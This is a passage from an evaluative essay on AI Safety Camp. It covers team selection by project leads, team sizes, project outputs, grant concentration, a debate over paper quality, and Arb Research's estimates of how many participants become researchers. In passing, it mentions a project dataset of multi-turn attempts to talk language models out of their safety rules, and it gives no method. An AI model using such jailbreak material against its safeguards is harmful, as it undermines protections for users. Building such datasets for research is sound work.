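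Kallay's position has some merit. The members were going to negotiate the plan among themselves, so their values would shape the project more than usual. A team of typical AI safety enthusiasts might have pulled it back towards the views it was meant to balance. But that concern only justifies asking applicants about their values in an interview, not rejecting a whole group without interviewing them.

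AI Safety Camp's proposal template sets no limit on whom leads may exclude. The organisers published Kallay's rule, so they presumably accepted it. The nearest thing to a limit is AI Safety Camp's advice to 10th-edition leads, which warned them about selecting for closeness to effective altruism. For the 9th edition, *AI Safety Camp 2024* directed questions about a project to its lead and gave a general address for anyone who could not reach the lead. A rejected applicant could complain to that address, but the organisers have published no appeal process.

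One such rule does little practical harm, since 26 other projects remained. The harm would be greater if several leads in the same field excluded the same people.

### Attentive leads and absent ones

The best-documented case of an absent lead comes from the 8th edition, when the organisers probably still chose the teams. Eleven people joined a project on using language models to extend human thinking. Their lead fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The members ran six smaller projects themselves and built, among other things, a writing plugin that asks its user questions. One member, Kanad Chakrabarti, was taking part in the camp for the third time when commenting under its fundraiser for the 11th edition that it was among the most welcoming environments available.

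That team recovered because its members could organise themselves. A lead who expects to be there every week may not think to select people for that ability.

Abram Demski's team in the 10th edition had the opposite experience. Demski, who works on the theory of trust between agents, gave a talk almost every week and also met each of the four members individually. Two of them became co-authors of Demski's paper. Another team that year had 23 people trying to interpret models that predict numerical sequences. If its lead had met each of the other 22 for half an hour a week, the meetings would have taken eleven hours, more than the camp's weekly minimum for all project work.

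*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists teams of two to 23 people for the 10th edition. Just over half had at most five people, the usual maximum. A lead who takes many people gives more newcomers a chance, but each probably gets less help.

Some projects are cancelled. The organisers announced 29 for the 9th edition and had 26 in January 2024. According to the April notice for the *AI Safety Camp final presentations*, "a few projects got cancelled", which may include the three already missing in January. For the 10th edition, the organisers announced 32 projects and later published summaries of 27. The other five may have been cancelled, or their teams may not have submitted summaries.

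Both projects that *AI Safety Camp 10* advertised without a lead seem to have gone ahead. In one, seven people studied where governments could intervene in the supply chain for AI training. The other, a video campaign meant to reach a million people a week, ended up with two people who made short videos and handed out flyers in San Francisco for three months.

The most encouraging sign is that at least seven team members from the 10th edition, including García Toro and Schoneveld, led or co-led projects in the 11th. They had already seen, as team members, how a lead's choice of team works out. People who had a bad time are much less likely to return or to comment on a fundraiser, so public accounts probably make the camp look better than it was for the average member. Linsefors did disclose the 8th-edition participant who regretted joining, but the organisers have not published dropout rates.

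### What the projects produce

The 27 summaries from the 10th edition differ as much as the teams do. A team of four found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers, and submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. Two other summaries, including Demski's, mention a finished or submitted paper. At least four describe a tool or a dataset, such as a large collection of attempts to talk models out of their safety rules over several turns. One reports free computing time as follow-on support. Four are only one sentence long and name a topic but no result.

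These counts are minimums. Leong's summary mentions no particular product, for example, but Leong said the team had produced great outputs.

Grants are much more concentrated. AI Safety Camp lists eleven projects from its first nine editions that later received a total of about $1.4 million. Three of them received 83% of it. The largest share, $594,000, went to an 8th-edition project that drafted safety standards for the EU's AI Act and grew into an organisation called AI Standards Lab. The second largest, $305,000, went to work led by Ellen, one of the organisers, on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all.

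### The dispute over quality

In the January 2024 discussion, Kwa pointed out that all but two of the papers the camp listed were from 2021 or earlier. One of the two appeared in a journal Kwa considered second-tier, and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A former participant replied that the list had only eight papers. Six papers in 2018–2021 and two in 2022–2023 would be a fall from 1.5 a year to one, too small a change to mean much.

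Ellen answered that the organisers do not push participants towards selective journals or conferences, and pointed to about 50 research outputs, many of them forum posts. Linsefors said most of the camp's value comes from what people learn. Kwa still thought peer review was worthwhile, because it is a basic check that work is new, clear and good enough, and because conferences introduce newcomers to experienced researchers.

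They disagree most clearly about a forum post by an 8th-edition team on "soft optimisation", the idea that an AI system should pursue a possibly flawed goal only to a limited degree. Kwa estimated that the post took 24 person-weeks and thought it slightly weaker than one of Kwa's own, which took nine. A team member said it took 12 to 15. The higher figure matches five people working ten hours a week for twelve weeks, which is 600 hours, or 15 full-time weeks. The team member added that they were beginners, spent much of the time learning, and found part-time research difficult.

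One of those beginners, Benjamin Kolb, led a new team on the same subject in the 10th edition. The team turned the theory into working methods, which did better than a standard approach in both of the team's test settings. A count of papers from the 8th edition would not include this work. But the follow-up also required a second team and another camp, so it does not show that the first team was efficient.

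The organisers' reply fits what they say the camp is for, but it makes a bad edition hard to recognise. Ellen did say that a relative fall in papers, grants and jobs from later editions would be concerning. Measured by grants, the 8th edition is the best so far and the 9th, with $20,000, is among the worst. That comparison is unfair to the 9th, because its projects had had a year less to raise money when the organisers published the list.

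All of Kwa's evidence about papers predates lead selection. Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker, objected to the newer camps, and other commenters took Habryka to mean that quality had fallen. Linsefors replied that Habryka might now be judging the camp more by its projects, or that the new format might produce projects Habryka finds less exciting. The former participant who had answered Kwa looked quickly at the 9th edition's projects and found them no worse on average than those of the 6th. This was surprising because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Neither view rests on a systematic comparison, and both mostly concern which projects the organisers accept, not whom the leads choose for their teams.

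Another former participant, from the 2021–22 edition, thought the camp had less impact than MATS but was clearly worth funding because it was about 50 times cheaper. The estimate is plausible per person. The organisers budgeted about $61,000 to run 25 projects in the 11th edition without stipends. At the 9th edition's average team size, that is about $440 per participant, and the current MATS stipend alone is about 43 times as much. For a donor, though, the relevant figure is the cost of each person who goes on to do useful work.

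### How many participants become researchers?

Arb Research, a research firm, tried to estimate that cost for the organisers. In January 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

The estimate rests mainly on the publication records of 101 people from the 4th, 5th and 6th editions. Twenty-one of them first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101.

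Arb also surveyed alumni, and four of the 24 who replied (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If nobody else felt that way, that would be 1.6% of all 249 participants. Very few reported a bad experience, and those who did were frustrated with how their project went or how their team was organised.

The 7.9% represents only eight people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb also had no comparison group, which is a bigger problem. Someone who gives up their evenings to an AI safety project may well have been about to start publishing anyway.

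Arb estimated the cost per new researcher by dividing a camp's cost by the number of participants who became researchers. A 100-person camp that costs $60,000 spends $12,000 per new researcher if 5% of participants become researchers. A camp of the same size that costs $300,000 spends $30,000 if 10% do. These are Arb's middle estimates, and its full range is $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, a year's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for someone learning to do this research averaged $53,000. At the survey's rate of 1.6%, however, the same two camps would spend $37,500 and $187,500 per new researcher.

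Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. Its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Leech stepped back and gave the work to Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but both directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. Arb also presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced, chosen from the few survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Ellen agreed that readers should take the assessment "with a grain of salt".

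Arb's figures cannot show whether leads choose well, because the three editions behind the main estimate ran online between about 2020 and 2022, when it is not clear that leads chose their own teams. Selection was probably also looser then. One participant recalled that the first camp admitted about 80% of applicants, whereas the camp now rejects most people.

### What lead selection could explain

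Letting leads choose their teams can explain some of what applicants face. Kallay could exclude a whole group because leads decide who joins and the organisers let the rule stand. It also helps explain why team sizes vary, since a lead can take 22 people or one. Even so, teams in the 8th edition already ranged from three to twelve people.

Letting project leads choose their teams is a poor explanation for the concentration of grants, since nearly all that money went to projects from the first eight editions. Lenient project acceptance is a better one. Linsefors said the camp's openness to many types of projects is why Habryka liked a few and disliked the rest. An organiser who accepts every reasonable plan should expect a few successes and many projects that achieve little, whoever picks the teams.

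Part-time work limits all the projects. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Steiner (2022) estimated a project at about a hundred hours of work, and beginners spend many of those hours learning the subject.

Money affects who can concentrate on the work. In the 10th edition, the organisers had stipends for leads and for members in low-income countries, but not for the other members, perhaps about 70 people. Leong, who received a stipend as a lead, said it reduced financial stress and left more attention for the project. Ellen considers the 3rd and 4th editions the worst. Both had very small budgets, and one ran while Ellen was burned out, the other during the sudden move online in the pandemic. Yet JJ Hepburn, who attended the 3rd, called the camp one of the most pivotal moments of their career.

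Different people probably chose the teams in the 8th and 9th editions, which makes those editions the obvious ones to compare. The camp also grew sharply and its staff shrank between the two, so if the 9th edition's teams turn out to have done worse, any of these changes could be the reason.
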